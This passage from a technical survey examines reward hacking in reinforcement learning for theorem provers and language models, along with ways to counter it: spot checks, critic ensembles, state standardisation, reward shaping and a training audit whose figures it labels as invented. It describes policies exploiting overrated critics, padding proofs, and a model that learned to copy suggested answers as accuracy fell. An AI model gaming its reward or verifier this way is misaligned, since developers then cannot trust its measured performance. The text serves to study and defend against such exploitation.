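where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The vector I estimates how training on that response would change the reward model's parameters, and g is the direction in which those parameters would have to move to raise the policy's average reward. If training on an overrated response would lower the policy's later rewards, the second term is negative and the response earns less now. The method improved on ordinary retraining with a 1-billion-parameter chat model, but its correction relies on an approximation because the exact calculation is too expensive.

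*RLAnything* (2026) describes a system that trains a policy and a step-reward model together. The paper proves that the reward model keeps learning to predict outcomes as long as its judgements of steps are better than random guesses. This condition is easy to meet on ordinary data, but it is most likely to fail on states the reward model overrates, and a policy that exploits the reward model is drawn to those states.

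A prover may also keep earning reward by staying in states that the longer search can neither prove nor disprove. If the developer leaves these states out of training, the critic keeps overrating them. Labelling them all zero would teach the critic to underrate difficult but true goals, which is how hard targets hurt HyperTree Proof Search.

### Correcting the reward with spot checks

A developer can also use long searches to correct the reward directly. Let s be the critic's score for a state and c the result of a check, for example 1 for a proof and 0 for a disproof. If the developer checks a random fraction ρ of the states, each checked state can earn

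s + (c − s)/ρ,

while the rest earn s. The average reward is then c. With checks on 5% of visits, an unprovable `False` that scores 0.8 usually earns 0.8, but a check changes this to −15.2, and the average is zero. Simply replacing s with c in the checked cases would leave an average of 0.76.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such a correction on a task outside theorem proving. When a model trained on a learned reward alone, the reward rose to 0.959 while accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318. The model had learned to copy a suggested answer almost every time. Replacing 5% of the scores with verified results left accuracy at 0.320. Using the same share of checks to correct the reward raised accuracy to 0.981, about the same as verifying everything.

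*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, checked only responses that the automatic verifier had accepted. Checking a quarter of them kept about 97% of the improvement from checking them all. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that, for the same expected penalty, frequent checks with mild penalties improved quality in chat models, while rare checks with severe penalties barely did. A penalty of −15.2 in one visit out of 20 may therefore be hard for a prover to learn from, even though the average penalty is correct.

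Checking a proof state also takes more compute than checking most answers, because each check is a long search. Many searches will end without a proof or a disproof, so the developer will have no value for c. If those states keep the critic's score, the prover can still exploit them.

### Lowering scores the critic is unsure about

A cautious critic lowers a score when it has little evidence for it. One method is to train several critics on different samples of the data and use the lowest score. Suppose three critics give `False` scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and give the state after induction 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35. `False` ranks higher on the average, at 0.6 against 0.4, but the state after induction ranks higher on the minimum, at 0.35 against 0.1. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ensembles in chat models, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

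In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce a single reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the reward model's score. They use the adjusted score to choose among a language model's answers, not to train that model. The table gives the accuracy when choosing from 512 answers.

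| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The small network had trained only on GSM8K answers. On the two less familiar benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. But a prover that always preferred typical states might never learn an unusual proof.

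In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of exploitation, with the largest reduction in simple grid worlds. The method measures uncertainty by the disagreement among value estimates and among simulated human raters, and it assumes that a reward's error grows with this uncertainty. In multimodal reasoning, Qiao and colleagues found that making a step critic more conservative improved its predictions and the selection of answers.

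In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, outputs were judged worse with an ensemble of reward models from different families than with no checks. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data could exploit rewards more when they later trained on their own outputs. That experiment made the policy conservative, not the reward, so it isn't direct evidence against conservative critics.

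A prover could still exploit mistakes that all the critics share. If they all learn from successful proofs, for example, they may all overrate an unprovable `False` goal. Disagreement between critics can't reveal an error caused by data missing from every training set. Running several critics also multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

In AlphaProof's search, Hubert and colleagues give each untried tactic the network's value for the current state minus a fixed penalty, so a tactic can look like an improvement only after the search has tried it. This takes less compute than adding critics, but once the search has tried a tactic, it uses the network's score for the new state, which may be too high.

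### Standardising the states

Software can remove some misleading features before a state reaches the critic. It could rename variables in a fixed order, sort hypotheses, delete case labels, and split every conjunction into separate goals. A state with the single goal `p ∧ q` would then look the same as a state with the two goals `p` and `q`, so a prover could not earn reward by moving between them.

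When Kripner and Straka's system samples a stored proof for training, it randomly renames hypotheses and goals and shuffles the hypotheses, changing the names in the tactics to match. This encourages the network to give equivalent states similar scores but doesn't guarantee it. AlphaProof's search merges tactics that lead to states differing only in names or the order of matching hypotheses, preferring shorter, faster ones. These methods address wording and duplicate work, but a developer would still need paired states to measure whether a critic had become harder to exploit.

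Fixed names are easiest to use if the critic and the policy are separate models. The policy can then read the original state and write `rw [ih]`, while the critic reads a version in which `ih` has become `h1`. A shared network would have to process both versions, which takes more compute. Standardising names can also remove useful information, since a hypothesis called `ih` often comes from induction.

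A prover can still change the state in ways that no simple clean-up can undo. Software can delete `True` from the hypotheses, but the prover could add `2 + 2 = 4` or any other irrelevant fact it can prove. Clean-up also doesn't help with states such as `h : n < 0 ⊢ False` and `h : 0 < n ⊢ False`, which differ mathematically.

### Changing how the score pays

If each step's reward is the difference in potential between successive states, and the final potential is zero, the shaping theorem guarantees that a prover gains nothing in the long run from reaching an overrated state. However, this also removes the information that could be used to rank failed attempts by their total reward. Other reward rules keep more of that information but offer less protection against overrated states.

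Scoring a state by its hardest goal prevents easy goals from masking a hopeless one, provided the critic gives the hopeless goal a low score. Hubert and colleagues add that it encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. But taking the minimum also tends to select scores that are too low by mistake. With four equally hard goals and independent errors, the lowest score is about one standard deviation too low on average. The prover may therefore learn to avoid useful splits, or to keep several claims together in one goal that the critic overrates.

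Payment only on success stops dead ends from earning anything but can still reward padding, which a cap on the total bonus would limit.

Fading multiplies the shaping reward by a weight that falls during training, so the prover gets help early on and eventually learns from the outcome alone. How far the weight must fall depends on the theorem. In the earlier trap example with end scores kept, the honest route succeeded 20% of the time, and a weight just below 0.53 was low enough. If that route succeeds only 1% of the time, the weight must fall below about 0.02.

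By the time the critic's weight is faded out, the prover may have almost stopped trying to prove theorems without exploiting the critic. If it makes a genuine try in one attempt out of 100 and 1% of those succeed, it will find about one proof in 10,000 attempts, which gives it little to relearn from. Under GRPO, the weight should also end at exactly zero, because even a tiny weight can dominate the training signal in groups where every attempt fails. Measuring how often the prover completes proofs as the weight fades would show whether it is recovering.

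*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, any policy that maximises the paper's step reward also maximises the outcome reward. The proof relies on every state from which success is impossible earning the lowest step reward. A critic that overrates such a state breaks this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the errors that matter most here.

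### Leaving the critic out of the reward

The simplest protection is to use the critic only to guide a search or choose practice theorems, as most of the step-by-step provers described earlier do. The policy then gets no reward for reaching a state that the critic scores highly. It also loses the extra reward on hard theorems, although a better search may still find proofs of some of them for the policy to learn from.

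A critic that only guides a search can still cause it to miss proofs. In VERITAS, Acharya and colleagues let the critic drop states it scores as hopeless, but the system keeps every theorem that the initial sampling has already proved.

Choosing theorems with a critic has a similar risk. Wu and colleagues stop searching for proofs of the lower-scoring half of their unproved statements. The prover may then abandon a true statement that the critic underrates and keep using compute on a false one that it overrates. Occasionally retrying a few rejected statements would help the developer find those the critic underrated. Developers still need to remove padded proofs from the policy's training data.

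### An audit during training

None of these measures guarantees that a prover won't learn to reach overrated states, but a developer can test for it.

1. Train two copies of the same prover on the same theorems with the same compute. One receives the critic's reward and the outcome reward, and the control receives only the outcome reward.
2. Save both at the start, halfway point and end of training, and run each saved version on the same held-out theorems without letting the critic guide it.
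3. From each run, sample 200 visits from the top 1% of critic scores and 200 from all visits, taking at most one per theorem from each group.
4. Give every sampled state the same large budget for proofs and for disproofs, using a fixed prover that is not being trained.
5. Plot the success rate that the critic predicts against the share of states proved.

The audit must use the same prover and budget throughout training, because a stronger prover at the end could hide a decline in the quality of the proof states. The critic's scores also need to be converted into probabilities of success under that budget. The conversion can be fitted to the random sample from the start of training and then kept fixed. If the critic is retrained, a saved copy of the original should also score the states, so that a change in the critic isn't mistaken for a change in the prover.

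These invented figures for the highest-scored states show what exploitation might look like.

| Prover | Predicted success | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both runs | 80% | 74% | 6% | 20% |
| Halfway, with critic's reward | 88% | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Halfway, control | 83% | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| End, with critic's reward | 95% | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| End, control | 85% | 80% | 4% | 16% |

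Selecting the highest scores makes some overrating likely even at the start. The control prover has no incentive to exploit the critic, so its gap, which stays at about 5 or 6 percentage points, shows how much overrating to expect without that incentive. The other prover's gap grows to 44 points. If the critic's average score also rose while the share of held-out theorems proved stayed flat or fell, exploitation would be the most likely explanation.

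Undecided states make the result less certain. Halfway through, between 66% and 88% of the rewarded prover's top states are provable, depending on how many undecided ones are true. The upper limit matches the critic's prediction, so the undecided states could all be provable but hard to finish. At the end, at most 79% are provable even if every undecided state is true, so the critic is overrating them. A rise in undecided states could also mean that the prover has begun to reach deeper parts of hard theorems. Doubling the budget for some undecided states would show whether the extra results were mostly proofs or disproofs.

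With 200 states per group, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance. The five rows of the table would require 2,000 checks, including the random samples. Wu and colleagues used an average of 7.4 CPU-hours on each statement that remained open. At that rate, the audit would take about 620 CPU-days, or 3% of the compute used in their whole project. The control run would probably take more compute than the checks.

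*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a similar design for models that write explanations with citations, a task where software can calculate the exact reward. Before training, it tested each automatic verifier on texts with known faults, such as padding or a wrong decision. It measured each verifier's average error, tendency to score too high, and how often the verifier preferred the worse of two texts. A verifier that couldn't detect padding preferred the worse text in 20.8% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a model was trained on that verifier, the verifier's reward became almost perfect while the exact reward fell behind. A control model trained on the exact reward didn't show this gap.

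The paired proof states described earlier could be used to test a progress critic before a model trains against it. The checks during training would still be necessary, because Tiwari and colleagues' results show that a critic can do well on prepared examples and still fail once training starts.
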